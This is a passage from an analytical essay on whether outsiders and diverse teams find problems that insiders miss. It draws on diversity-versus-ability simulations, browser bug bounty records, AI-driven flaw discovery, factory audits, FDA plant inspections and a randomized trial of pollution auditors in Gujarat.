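The simulation itself has held up in replications by Thompson and by Grim and colleagues. Grim and colleagues ran it on 1,000 landscapes with groups of nine, and the random group averaged 94.82, against 92.53 for the highest-ability group, and won 97.6 percent of the time. A further replication, *[Re] Groups of diverse problem-solvers outperform groups of highest-ability problem-solvers* (2022), qualifies the result with "most of the time" in its full title.

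Thompson objected to Hong and Page's explanation. Computer scientists have long known that adding randomness can improve an algorithm, and she thought Hong and Page had rediscovered this and labelled it diversity. To test the idea, she built groups that were as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure. These groups did worse than the median of 200 random groups.

However, that measure compares two agents' numbers position by position, so it rates (1, 3) and (3, 1) as completely different although they have the same jumps. Grim and colleagues instead counted how many of the available numbers a group's members have between them. In *Wisdom of Crowds, Wisdom of the Few*, an earlier version of their paper, they built groups one agent at a time, repeating as few numbers as possible. These groups beat the random ones. Daniel Singer, one of Grim's colleagues, published a separate defence showing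 that, on some measures of diversity, diverse groups beat random groups.

I take this objection to be answered, at least for the model.

Choosing agents at random is an easy way to get a wide range of methods when nobody knows who uses which. An organization that knows which methods its staff use would do better to look for people who use different ones.

### When the best performers win

A more damaging criticism concerns what Hong and Page count as ability. Because the values on the circle are random, doing well on one landscape helps an agent little on the next. *Wisdom of Crowds, Wisdom of the Few* reports a correlation of only 0.16 between agents' scores on two random landscapes. Grim and colleagues suggest that the "best" agents are better described as the luckiest. Skill should carry over to similar tasks, so someone who judges cars' fuel efficiency well should be able to do it for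 next year's models too.

To let skill carry over from one landscape to another, the researchers made the landscapes smoother by setting random heights only at some points and joining them with straight slopes. With an average spacing of just two points, the correlation between scores on different landscapes rose to 0.96. Certain jumps were now useful almost everywhere. A jump of 1 climbs any slope, and a jump of 12 has the best chance of clearing a valley.

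Once the average spacing exceeded four points, the groups of top scorers did slightly better than the random groups. At a spacing of six, they averaged 0.760 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the random groups averaged 0.756.

Other changes to the model favour variety again. Random groups regained the lead when the longest available jump was at least about three times the spacing, which gave more methods to choose from. They also did relatively better when groups were larger and when a "tournament" replaced the relay. In a tournament, all the agents search from the same point and the group moves to the best point that any of them finds. Hong and Page had reported that using a relay or a tournament made no apparent difference.

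Groups that mixed top scorers with random agents often did best. In tournaments, every mixed group of nine beat both the nine top scorers and the nine random agents, and groups with three or four top scorers did best. In relays on the smoother landscapes, the best groups had about seven or eight top scorers. Grim and colleagues rescaled these results so that the best group always scored 1 and the worst 0, so the scores show how the groups ranked but not how much an organization would gain from mixing.

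Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, give another reason why skill helped so little in the original model. Ten random agents have 30 jump sizes between them, drawn from only 12 possible sizes. Nearly half of such groups have all 12, and only 13 percent lack two or more. The random group can therefore try almost every permitted jump, so knowing which jumps to try gives a more skilled group little advantage.

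Having every jump size can't fully explain the random group's advantage. When jumps go up to 20, ten random agents have on average only 16 of the 20 sizes, yet Hong and Page found a larger advantage for the random group than with a lower maximum. A group evidently doesn't need every size to win, as long as it has many more than its rival.

Reijula and Kuorikoski then added a "stairway" to the circle, a series of rising values that an agent can climb only with the right combination of jumps. This gave some agents a real skill, and groups of top scorers generally beat random groups. Random groups caught up when they had more than about ten members, and did slightly better when the groups were large and the stairway needed many different jumps.

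They also tried an older model of Hong and Page's, in which a solution is a string of yes-or-no decisions and each agent knows a few ways of flipping them. Once they varied the starting point and the order in which agents used their methods, they found no systematic difference between the two kinds of group. They think that diversity may well beat ability in many real situations, but that these models can't show when.

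A team chosen only for high individual scores can lose to a more varied one, because its members may all get stuck in the same place. How often this happens depends on the problem, the size of the team and the range of methods available. A manager who knows none of these has little reason to prefer a random team, and somewhat more reason to combine high scorers with people who use different methods.

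### How well the model fits a search for threats

Hong and Page's agents search for one best answer, so only the point where they stop counts. A team that looks for threats keeps everything its members find. If a nurse reports a shared login and an engineer reports an unprotected server, the hospital has two threats to deal with and doesn't have to choose between them. The coverage formula describes this situation, and under it a mixed team can do better without any relay.

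A second copy of an agent adds nothing in Hong and Page's model, but a second identical insider in the earlier example still found new flaws. Chance affects what a person notices on a given day, so a second skilled tester of the same kind is worth more than the model implies.

The theorem's third condition causes a more serious problem. It requires that whenever the group could do better, some available agent can see how. In a search for threats, this means assuming that there are no type C flaws, the ones that no tester would recognize. But the hospital wants to find out whether anyone available would recognize the missing threats.

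Hong and Page's agents also agree on the value of every point and ignore any jump to a worse one. Testers can disagree about whether something is a threat at all. A varied team might produce more false alarms as well as more discoveries, and the model doesn't account for the time someone would have to spend checking the false alarms.

The relay does fit one part of the work, building an attack out of several small weaknesses. Suppose one tester finds that the hospital's help desk resets passwords for anyone who gives a staff number, and another notices that staff numbers are legible on the badges in the hospital's publicity photographs. Neither finding looks serious alone, but together they let a stranger into the records. *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?* calls this sort of progress "baton-passing" and treats it as worth studying even though diversity "doesn't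 really trump ability".

When people build on one another's work, a later recruit can add more than an earlier one. Reijula and Kuorikoski found that, in the model with yes-or-no decisions, the newest member added more than the previous one 12 to 23 percent of the time, depending on group size. On average, though, each new member added less than the one before.

A hospital's testers have to talk to each other to combine their findings, and variety can make that harder. Hong and Page left communication out of their model, but they expected people who represent a problem differently to have trouble understanding one another's solutions. They suggested that firms might hire people who see a problem in similar terms but search for solutions in different ways. Testers who work separately and hand in lists avoid most of this trouble, but they lose the chance to connect the help desk and the photographs.

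### Evidence from real teams

Reijula and Kuorikoski observe that the claim that diversity beats ability rests mainly on models, not controlled experiments. The two effects are hard to separate by watching existing teams, because members may differ in both skill and outlook.

In a 2017 *Harvard Business Review* article, *Teams Solve Problems Faster When They're More Cognitively Diverse*, Alison Reynolds and David Lewis reported that they had run a timed strategy exercise more than 100 times and seen no relationship between a group's performance and its mix of ages, sexes and ethnicities. They then measured how the members of six teams preferred to handle knowledge and use expertise. The three teams whose members' preferences varied most finished in good time, while the other three were slow or failed.

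There are only 20 ways to choose three teams from six, so even if cognitive diversity made no difference, the three most varied teams would be the three most successful about one time in 20. The teams may also have differed in skill. The result is a reason to run a larger study, but organizations should not base their hiring on it.

*The Relationship Between Team Diversity and Team Performance*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Lukas Wallrich and colleagues, combined 2,638 results from 615 reports. It covered demographic diversity, job-related diversity (such as differences in professional background) and cognitive diversity. Each had a positive average correlation with performance, but all were below 0.1. The relationship was more positive for complex tasks and for tasks that called for creativity or innovation.

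A correlation of 0.1 is slight. If variety and performance both follow a bell curve, the more varied of two randomly chosen teams would perform better about 53 percent of the time. That gives little reason to expect variety alone to transform a team.

It is less clear how far the finding applies to red teams. Most work teams have to agree on a plan and carry it out together, so misunderstandings can cancel some of what they gain from variety. Testers who search separately and pool their lists don't need to agree on much. The railway signalling experiment, which favoured combining two methods, is closer to their situation. Variety may therefore help a red team more than an ordinary work team, but only if its members differ in what they can find.

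## What outside hackers find compared with internal testers

Software companies record who reported each security flaw, so software is a good field for checking whether outsiders and staff find different things. The records are large, but they come from ordinary work, in which the two groups had different tasks, tools and rewards. Interviews with both groups suggest some possible reasons for the differences in what they find.

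### How testers and hackers describe their work

Votipka, Stevens and colleagues (2018), in *Hackers vs. Testers*, interviewed 10 software testers and 15 "white-hat" hackers, who look for flaws to report, often through bug bounties. Both groups described the same process. They gathered background on a program, worked out how it behaved, looked for places where it accepted user input, tried inputs that might cause trouble, recognized flaws, and reported them.

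The main difference was that the hackers had met a wider variety of flaws than the testers. This probably matters most when a tester has to recognize a flaw. Two people can watch a program give the same odd response, and only the one who has met that kind of flaw before will realize that it is a security problem. In the example of the system with 100 flaws, wider experience would raise a tester's chance of finding the type B flaws that staff rarely think of. It might also let the tester find a few type C flaws, which no tester would otherwise have recognized.

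Testers inside the company could talk to the developers, which helped them report flaws in terms the developers understood. But working so closely with the developers could also hide mistaken assumptions about how the program worked, because a tester who shares an assumption is unlikely to test it. A hacker who has to work out the program's behaviour from outside may never learn that something is supposed to be impossible, and so may try it.

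The testers were more demographically mixed, but the hackers had encountered a wider variety of flaws. A company that wanted a broader search and recruited for demographic variety alone would have chosen the wrong group here. Twenty-five people are too few to establish a general rule, but they are enough to show that a more demographically diverse group doesn't always have experience with a wider range of flaws.

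One tester said that outside reviews found fewer flaws after security specialists joined her team. If the specialists were the reason, much of what the outside reviewers had contributed was a professional background that the company could get by hiring. But this is one person's recollection, and the product may have been getting safer for other reasons. The interviews also record only how people describe a search, and two people who give the same description may still look in different places.

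### Thirty-one thousand reports on two browsers

In *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023) examined what each group reported. They collected 25,358 valid security reports on Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, and 6,066 on Mozilla's Firefox. Outsiders filed 12,221 of the Chromium reports and 1,837 of the Firefox ones.

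To separate internal from external reports for Chromium, the researchers started from the reporter's email address, counting Google addresses and Google's automated tools as internal. They then looked for reports that staff had filed on behalf of an outsider. Mozilla staff had filed about 650 of these. The researchers could identify the actual outside reporter for 98 percent of Chromium's external reports, and they estimated that the Firefox split was 97 percent accurate.

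Atefi and colleagues classed reporters as internal or external by who employed them, which is only one way to define an outsider. One person they classed as external had worked on Chrome's security team from 2008 to 2013, left Google, and later earned bounties for reporting flaws in the same browser. Someone looking for an unfamiliar point of view might not count a former member of the security team as an outsider.

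External and internal reports differed in every respect the researchers tested: the kind of weakness, the part of the browser, the programming language, the severity and the release. Among internal Chromium reports, the most common weakness, at 32.5 percent, was a memory buffer error, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory set aside for it. Among external reports, it was an expired pointer, which leads a program to use memory it has already given up. In Firefox, memory buffer errors were the most common weakness in both groups, but staff most often reported flaws in the component that turns a page's JavaScript into fast machine code, while outsiders most often reported flaws in the component that handles the page's structure.

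External reports were also more likely than internal ones to concern stable releases, the versions that ordinary people use. For Chromium, 78.9 percent of external reports did, compared with 50.1 percent of internal reports. For Firefox, the figures were about 58 and 46 percent. Most of the remaining reports concerned development releases, which few people other than testers run.

### How often a second person finds the same flaw

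Atefi and colleagues counted a duplicate report as a rediscovery if it came from a different person. Rediscovery should be more common when more people are looking and when a flaw stays open for longer, so the rates mean little without those two figures:

| | Chromium, stable | Chromium, development | Firefox, stable | Firefox, development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside reporters | 1,297 | 198 | 413 | 285 |
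| Average days to a fix | 81 | 12 | 74 | 103 |
| Flaws found again | 8.6% | 4.3% | 9.3% | 12.4% |

Chromium's stable releases had six and a half times as many outside reporters as its development releases, and their flaws stayed open six and a half times as long, but the rediscovery rate was only twice as high. Atefi and colleagues infer that flaws in stable releases are harder to find, presumably because people already found many of the easy ones during development.

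For flaws that were still open, the chance of rediscovery was highest in the first few days after the first report, then fell quickly and levelled off at a low rate. One would expect this pattern from a mixture of easy flaws, which several people find at about the same time, and hard ones, which can stay hidden for years. If every flaw were equally hard to find and people searched at a steady rate, the chance would stay the same from day to day.

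Attackers and governments sometimes keep flaws secret to use them. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, cite an estimate that other people rediscover only about 5.7 percent of these secret flaws each year. Three of the four browser rates are higher, even though most of the browser flaws were open for much less than a year. One possible reason is that a flaw is more useful to keep secret if other people are unlikely to find it.

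None of these rates measures the overlap between insiders and outsiders, because they pool all duplicate reports. An employee repeating an outsider's discovery counts the same as one outsider repeating another's.

### Whether staff could have found the same flaws

Atefi and colleagues conclude that bounty programmes complement the expertise of internal teams. That may be right, but the records would look much the same if staff and outsiders were equally able and had looked in different places. If two nurses with identical training checked a hospital for security problems, one in the wards and the other in the offices, their lists would have little in common, even though either nurse could have written the other's. It is also possible to conclude wrongly that two groups find the same flaws, since their lists can contain the same proportion of each kind of flaw without sharing a single one.

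Staff and bounty hunters have good reasons to look in different places. Managers decide what staff work on. Bounty programmes usually pay only for the first report of a flaw, so outsiders benefit from avoiding code that the company's own people and tools are already searching.

Automated tools are a serious problem for the comparison. *On the Benefits of Bug Bounty Programs*, an earlier study by the same group (Sivagnanam, Atefi and colleagues, 2021), separated internal Chromium reports into 4,127 that staff had made by hand and 7,505, nearly two thirds of the total, that came from automated tools. Most of the automated reports came from ClusterFuzz, which feeds the browser large numbers of test inputs.

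About 90 percent of the reports that staff made by hand concerned stable releases, compared with 81 percent of external reports. About half of the automated reports concerned the newest development build. Staff were therefore at least as focused on stable releases as outsiders were, and the large gap in the 2023 figures comes from automated testing tools.

Other differences remained after excluding reports of flaws found with the tools. In stable releases, memory buffer errors made up 43 percent of the manual internal reports for which the kind of weakness was known, and 22 percent of the external ones. Outsiders reported relatively more flaws in the user interface, such as menus and windows, while staff reported relatively more flaws of high or critical severity.

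These differences are statistically significant, but with thousands of reports even a slight difference will be. Cramér's V is a standard measure of how strongly two things are related, on a scale from 0 to 1. Calculated from the published figures for stable releases, it is about 0.14 between who filed a report and its severity, which is weak, and about 0.5 between who filed it and the part of the browser affected. The large number of rarely affected parts inflates the second figure. Still, staff and outsiders seem to have differed more in where they looked than in how serious their findings were.

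The data on kinds of weakness are also limited. The researchers took the weakness type from a public catalogue that had entries for only 15 percent of the valid reports, and some of those entries left the type out. Severity labels were missing from 49 percent of all external reports but only 3 percent of those about stable releases, so the comparison within stable releases is more reliable.

Developers fixed half of the Chromium flaws within eight days of the first report, which left little time for anyone else to find them. A low rate of rediscovery is therefore weak evidence that outsiders find flaws that staff can't.

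To find out, a company would have to run the fair comparison described earlier and delay its fixes until both staff and outsiders had finished testing. The browser records contain no such comparison.

Chromium's source code is also public, so its bounty hunters could read the same code as Google's staff. This makes it easier to attribute the remaining differences to people's skills, tasks and rewards. But the results may not apply to a company whose outside testers can see only the finished product. Those testers would also have less access than staff, and might find fewer flaws or quite different ones.

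### The flaws that attackers used

Atefi and colleagues point out that an outsider's report is worth little if staff would have found the flaw in time anyway, or if no attacker would ever have found it. They therefore looked for flaws that attackers were known to have exploited, and found 37 in Chromium and 18 in Firefox.

All 37 of the Chromium flaws and 16 of the 18 Firefox flaws affected stable releases. This is unsurprising, since an attacker gains little from a flaw in a version that hardly anyone runs. Outsiders' reports fit this pattern more closely than internal reports do when automated tools are counted as internal. Reports from Chromium's human testers fit it even more closely.

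The exploited flaws were also more severe. Of the exploited Firefox flaws with a severity label, 62.5 percent were critical, compared with 25.8 percent of external reports. Exploited flaws most often affected XPConnect, which connects JavaScript to the rest of the browser. Outsiders reported flaws in XPConnect fairly rarely, and staff reported flaws in another component more often.

Atefi and colleagues suggest that bounty programmes should pay hackers to concentrate on the kinds of flaw that attackers use, but they warn that their sample may be too small to generalize from. The warning deserves more weight than the suggestion. If one kind of flaw made up 10 percent of everything attackers used, a random sample of 18 exploited flaws would contain none of that kind about 15 percent of the time. Even the share of exploited Firefox flaws that affect stable releases could plausibly be anywhere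 from 67 to 97 percent. When flaws were sorted by kind of weakness, too many categories were empty to test exploited flaws against external reports.

The results also depend heavily on how researchers decide whether someone has exploited a flaw. In 2021, Sivagnanam and colleagues searched Chromium's records for phrases such as "zero day" and "exploited in the wild", and counted 170 exploited flaws. The 2023 study started from a US government catalogue of exploited flaws and added others by searching comments. It found 37, although its records covered an additional year and a half.

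| Exploited Chromium flaws | 2021 study | 2023 study |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 170 | 37 |
| Affecting stable releases | 71% | 100% |
| Most common weakness | Resource management error | Memory buffer error |
| Severity, compared with external reports | No significant difference | Significantly different |

A manager who read the first study might have offered hackers more for resource management errors, then switched to memory buffer errors two years later. The first study had weakness types for only 31 of its 170 flaws. Both studies also leave out flaws that attackers used without anyone noticing, which may be the ones a company most needs to know about.

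Sivagnanam and colleagues found that outsiders had reported 92 of the 170 flaws. This suggests that bounty hunters and attackers find many of the same flaws, but it doesn't show how many of those reports arrived before the attack.

A bounty can be worth paying even if outsiders find nothing that staff would have missed. *Crowdsourcing from Hackers* models a firm and several hackers racing to find a single flaw. A hacker who finds it first can report it for a reward or misuse it. The reward persuades some hackers who would otherwise have attacked to report the flaw, so it can benefit the firm even when hackers are inefficient at finding flaws. Everyone in the model is looking for the same flaw, so none of the benefit comes from a different point of view. So a bounty programme that pays for itself is poor evidence that outsiders see different threats.

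### What happens as a bounty programme ages

If each person can find only some of the flaws in a piece of software, a company should need new people from time to time. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, looked for signs of this in data up to February 2016 from 35 public programmes on HackerOne, a website through which companies run bug bounties.

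Most programmes received a burst of valid reports within weeks of opening. After that, the typical rate fell roughly in proportion to

$$t^{-0.4}$$

where *t* is the number of weeks since the launch. On this curve, the rate in the tenth week is about 40 percent of the rate in the first, and in the hundredth week it is 16 percent. There were exceptions: Twitter's programme produced reports at an almost constant rate, and the busiest period for the Russian social network VKontakte came months after its launch.

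The decline that Maillart and colleagues found is slower than the $1/t$ that Brady and colleagues derived for repeated testing. New people joining would help explain the difference, but the two curves are hard to compare because Brady and colleagues counted tests and Maillart and colleagues counted weeks.

Programmes with twice as many researchers received, on average, 2.14 times as many reports. Maillart and colleagues take this as a reason to recruit widely. But hackers may also prefer programmes where there is more to find, which would produce the same pattern even if each extra person added little.

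Within one programme, most researchers found only a few bugs and a small number found many. Maillart and colleagues describe each person's contribution as limited, but the limit is unclear because the paper's text gives about 40 finds and a caption gives 400. The shape of the distribution is clearer, and on a curve like the one they fitted, the most productive fifth of researchers would account for about half of all finds.

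They also worked out why a hacker might leave. Let $P_k$ be the chance that a researcher gets as far as a *k*th find in one programme, and $R_k$ the total reward by that point. Across the 35 programmes, the expected payoff was roughly

$$P_k \times R_k \propto k^{-1.85} \times k^{1.40} = k^{-0.45}$$

A hacker who finds 20 bugs in one programme instead of 10 earns about 2.6 times as much in total, because later bugs tend to pay more. But so few people get that far that the expected payoff falls by more than a quarter. For someone who hunts in many programmes, the expected payoff rises slowly with the number of finds $k$, in proportion to $k^{0.19}$. Hackers therefore do better by moving between programmes, and they seem to do so. For each new programme that opened in a given month, existing programmes received on average about 1.2 fewer reports.

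### Whether to replace testers or keep them

Maillart and colleagues advise companies to put more effort into recruiting new researchers than into keeping those who have already done well. They think that each researcher has a particular combination of skills and habits of mind, and soon runs out of bugs they can find in any one piece of software. For the same reason, they criticize Uber for designing its 2016 bounty programme partly to choose hackers to hire. They argue that people who didn't want a job might lose interest, and that a few permanent staff could not replace a changing crowd.

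Whether to recruit new hackers depends on why the current ones stop finding bugs. They may have run out of ideas, the easy bugs may have all been found, or another company may be paying better. A newcomer with different methods solves the first problem. If the easy bugs are gone, a newcomer who searches in the usual way will do no better than the person who left. If the problem is pay, the company could raise it. Maillart and colleagues could not tell these explanations apart because they had no data on how long people spent searching.

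Low rewards seem to have discouraged some outside hackers from reporting bugs to Google. In July 2024 the company raised the rewards in its main bounty programme, including the maximum for the most important targets, which went from $31,337 to $101,010. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) compared the next six months with the 18 months before. Google's reviewers marked 28 reports as exceptionally good in the six months after the change (4.67 a month), compared with 27 in the previous 18 months (1.5 a month). There was no significant change in two other Google programmes whose rewards had stayed the same.

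People who had reported to the programme before the change accounted for much of the increase in high-value bugs, and their share of those bugs rose. The number of newcomers each month stayed about the same, but a small group of them were unusually productive.

The veterans could evidently still find more. Wang and colleagues suggest that the veterans may always have been able to find the harder bugs but had not thought them worth the effort at the old prices. The before-and-after comparison uses small numbers, and the researchers could have missed changes in rewards or tools elsewhere. Even so, it suggests that an organization with a policy of letting good people go could miss many bugs, especially when a few people find so many of them.

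For a company with a regular group of testers, there is stronger evidence for adding newcomers than for replacing veterans. If a veteran starts submitting fewer reports, the company has reason to offer a harder target or better pay before looking for a substitute.

### Searches by AI

Nearly all of these records date from when people and conventional tools did the searching. Lbath and colleagues report that by October 2025, AI agents had found, confirmed and fixed flaws in real software without human help. In 2026 the number of publicly catalogued flaws rose to 2.3 times the 2025 figure. Only 2.4 to 2.8 percent of the new entries list an AI system as the finder, but that share is probably too low because entries don't have to describe the tools used.

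Everyone had missed some of the newly found flaws for years. Where researchers could date the faulty code, reports of severe flaws at least ten years old were 6 to 11 times as common as in 2025. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found flaws in code that experts and automated tools had examined for years, and independent firms confirmed 90.6 percent of the 1,752 findings they assessed. Evidently, staff and outside hackers had shared some blind spots, or both had lacked the time to look everywhere. The figures can't separate these explanations, because an AI system searches differently and also searches much more.

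*HoF-Bench* (2026) comes closer to separating them. It tests whether AI systems can rediscover known flaws when given the source files that contain them. A system gets credit only for identifying the exact flaw, not just the right file or kind of weakness. No single run found most of the flaws, and repeating the search found more. Splitting the same number of runs among different models found still more, because some models caught flaws that others missed.

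With the code and the total number of attempts held fixed, adding a different searcher helped more than giving the same searcher more attempts. The browser records could not provide this comparison. But the searchers were language models, and an AI system had originally found every flaw in the test, so the result can't show how many flaws only a person would notice, or whether a hacker and an employee differ as much as two models do.

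## What audits show about familiarity, training and pay

Staff and bounty hunters differ in several ways at once, so researchers can't tell from the browser records which difference matters. They can get closer to an answer by studying audits of clothing factories that supply foreign brands. The auditors are all outsiders to the factory, and many work for the same company. But some have visited the factory before, some have more training than others, and either the brand or the factory may pay for the visit. With enough audits, researchers can study these differences separately.

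*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) describes a case from 2012, when auditors certified that a factory in Pakistan met a respected standard for working conditions. Weeks later a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped by locked emergency exits and barred windows. Noticing a locked exit takes no special training, but the auditors may have overlooked the exits, or seen that they were locked and not reported it, or the managers may have unlocked them for the visit.

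Suppose a factory has *V* violations on the day of an audit. The auditor notices a share *d* of them, and writes down a share *w* of those. The number in the report is then

$$R = V \times d \times w$$

If a factory has 10 violations and an auditor notices 80 percent of them and reports 80 percent of those, the report lists 6.4 on average. That number would be lower if the factory were better or the auditor were less observant or less candid, and the number alone can't show which was the cause. The share noticed, *d*, also depends on effort, so even an observant auditor will notice very little if they spend the afternoon in the manager's office.

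### Seventeen thousand factory audits

Short and colleagues obtained records of 16,795 audits that one of the world's largest auditing companies carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. About 70 percent of the audits took place in China. The auditors checked whether factories followed the brands' rules on matters such as child labour, working hours, wages and fire safety. The researchers counted only the kinds of violation that the company said auditors interpreted the same way everywhere, and found an average of 6.5 per audit.

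They compared different audits of the same factory to avoid comparing good factories with bad ones. They also allowed for the year, the size of the team, the brand's home country, whether the visit was a surprise, whether it was a follow-up to known problems, and how many times the company had already audited the factory. The company told them it assigned auditors by language, availability and the need for a qualified leader. If so, there is no obvious reason returning auditors would have been sent to factories that were having a good year.

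| Difference between audits | Change in violations reported |
|---|---|
| Someone on the team had audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| The supplier or its agent paid, not the brand | 8% fewer |
| All-female team, compared with all-male | 6% more |
| Mixed team, compared with all-male | 7% more |
| One more training course (most trained member) | 2% more |
| Six years with the company, compared with two (longest-serving member) | About 9% more |
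| Someone on the team had a graduate degree | No clear difference |

None of these effects is large. They multiply in the researchers' model, so an all-male team with a returning member, paid by the supplier, would report about 18 percent fewer violations, or roughly one fewer per audit, than a mixed-gender team of newcomers paid by the brand.

The familiarity effect is also the least certain of the statistically significant effects in the table. Its margin of error runs from less than 1 percent to about 8 percent. When Short and colleagues looked only at teams of two or more, or left out each factory's first audit, the estimate fell to about 3 percent and was no longer statistically significant. The training effect also weakened in both checks, while the effects of payer and gender held up.

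Experience of the job and experience of a particular factory seem to have opposite effects on what auditors report. Auditors reported more violations as their years with the company increased, levelling off at about six years. They reported fewer violations on a second visit to the same factory. On these figures, the best choice would be an experienced auditor who has never been to the factory, rather than the novice that "fresh eyes" might suggest.

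Training is the easiest result to interpret. The company's courses included reading national labour law and spotting falsified payrolls, and auditors can't report a false payroll they don't recognize. Auditors reported about one more violation per audit for every seven extra courses they had taken, though keen auditors may have taken more courses. General education made no detectable difference. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Auditor Working Conditions Limit Supply Chain Transparency* argues for giving auditors both better training, which helps them notice violations, and better protection, which makes it safer to report them.

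The gender result could have several causes. Short and colleagues cite research suggesting that women search more thoroughly and apply rules more strictly. But auditors also told them that most factory workers were women, who spoke more openly to other women, so teams that included a woman may have learned more because workers told them more. Mixed teams did not report significantly more than all-female teams, so there is little sign that mixing genders itself helped. Demographic differences may matter more in an audit that depends on interviews than in a search through software, which doesn't require people to confide in the tester.

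### Whether a returning auditor sees less, reports less or finds a better factory

An auditor can return to a factory only after its first audit, and later audits find fewer violations. The average count fell from 9.1 at a factory's first audit to 6.6 at its second and 5.4 at its third. A simple comparison of returning and new auditors would therefore wrongly attribute some of this decline to familiarity. After controlling for other factors, Short and colleagues still found 2.2 fewer violations at the third audit than at the first, but only 0.3 fewer when an auditor returned.

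Some of the general decline in violations is probably real improvement, but factories may also learn what auditors look for and hide it better. Although the researchers allowed for the typical decline, a factory might improve faster when the same auditor returns to check on earlier advice. In that case, the missing 0.3 violations would reflect real improvement.

If the factory hasn't improved, the auditor is either noticing less or reporting less. Short and colleagues expected both. People tend to look again where they found something before, and an auditor who has become friendly with a manager may give the manager the benefit of the doubt, or take a bribe. Shorter visits are another possible explanation. Several managers of auditing firms said in interviews that a returning auditor could finish sooner because they already knew the site and its staff, and a shorter visit could easily miss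 4 percent of the violations. The researchers say they can't identify the mechanism from their data.

Restaurant inspections in Florida give better evidence about attention. In *A Tale of Repetition*, Jin and Lee (2018) found that a new inspector reported 13 to 18 percent more violations than the previous inspector had recorded on a second visit, after allowing for some inspectors being stricter than others. They think this is probably because inspectors pay more attention the first time they see a place.

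Jin and Lee's earlier paper, *Inspection Technology, Detection and Compliance* (2013), supports this. Florida gave its inspectors a handheld device that reminded them of about 1,000 possible violations, and inspectors who used it detected 11 percent more violations. The simplest explanation is that they had been forgetting to check things, since a reminder doesn't make anyone braver or less friendly with the owner. The device might also have made violations easier to record or made inspectors feel watched. If forgetting was the problem, a good checklist could provide some of what an organization hopes to get from a newcomer, at lower cost.

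A checklist helps an inspector remember only what is on it, and Affinity Health Plan's list of risks left out the photocopiers. The factory audits and restaurant inspections have the same limitation, because they compare a site with an existing list of rules. They can show that a newcomer finds more instances of known problems, but not that a newcomer is more likely to think of a new kind.

### Inspectors who go back to the same plant

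Another way around the difficulty is to measure what happens after an inspection instead of counting violations. Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017), in *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, did this for medical device factories, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally inspects every two years. Plants that do well in a good inspection should have fewer product recalls afterwards. Recalls are also harder for a plant or an inspector to manipulate than a violation count.

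The researchers compared 4,767 inspections from 2000 to 2006 with 2,863 recalls. When the inspector was new to the plant, a good result predicted a 31 percent lower risk of a recall than a poor one, according to Medical Xpress' *A fresh set of eyes* (2017). When the inspector had been there before, the result did not predict the risk of a recall. Regardless of the result, the risk of a recall was 21 percent higher after an inspector's second visit than after the first, and 57 percent higher after the third. The figure for third visits is based on much less data, with 171 third visits compared with 1,285 second visits.

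The government, not the plant, hires and pays FDA inspectors, but a friendly relationship with the plant could still make them lenient. An online appendix to *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* tests whether inspectors who knew a plant were less likely to give it the most serious grade, which calls for official action. It finds no evidence that they were, but the estimate is consistent with odds up to 18 percent lower or 27 percent higher with each earlier visit.

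If returning inspectors' grades stayed as harsh but stopped predicting recalls, the inspectors may have been writing up the wrong problems. They may have failed to notice the problems that lead to recalls, or the plant may have learned what they check. A manager who has watched an inspector work knows which records the inspector asks for, and can keep those in order while neglecting other things. Siemsen similarly suggests that familiarity allows a plant to relax its standards.

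One detail in the appendix favours an explanation of this kind. In 73 percent of repeat visits, the inspector had also carried out the plant's previous inspection, and the extra risk was associated with these back-to-back visits. When an inspector returned after a colleague's visit, the risk was about 40 percent lower. If familiarity with a plant made inspectors less observant, it is hard to see why a colleague's visit would reverse the effect. Managers who can't predict which inspector will come next have more reason to keep everything in order. The colleague's report may also give the returning inspector new things to look for. Only 423 visits involved an inspector returning after a colleague, so the pattern would benefit from a second study.

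These inspectors were not assigned at random. For example, they returned more often to plants that made the riskiest devices, and the researchers had to adjust for that. The pattern held when the researchers compared each inspector's return visits with the same inspector's first visits to other plants, so it doesn't come simply from bad inspectors making more return visits.

Ball and colleagues estimated that never sending an inspector back to the same plant would prevent about 100 recalls a year, a fifth of the total, and add $800,000 to travel costs (INFORMS, *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations*, 2017). That would be a low cost, at $8,000 per recall prevented. The estimate assumes that familiarity causes the additional recalls, and the FDA had not tried the policy.

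### A trial that changed who chose and paid the auditor

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there had had to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions three times a year and sent a report to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

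The researchers took all 473 eligible plants around two cities and randomly assigned about half of them to a new system, which differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), compared with an average of 24,000 under the old system.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
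- In the second year, the more accurate auditors earned more.

Near the end of the trial, the engineers also repeated readings at plants under the old system, where auditors didn't know that anyone would check. The researchers could therefore compare the reports with a measure of actual conditions, which Short and colleagues lacked.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants were within the legal limit for particulates, the soot and dust from a boiler chimney. The engineers found that 59 percent were above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent of the engineers' readings. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit.

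The new system cut these false readings by about 80 percent, but 39 percent of the auditors' particulate readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14 percent of the engineers'.

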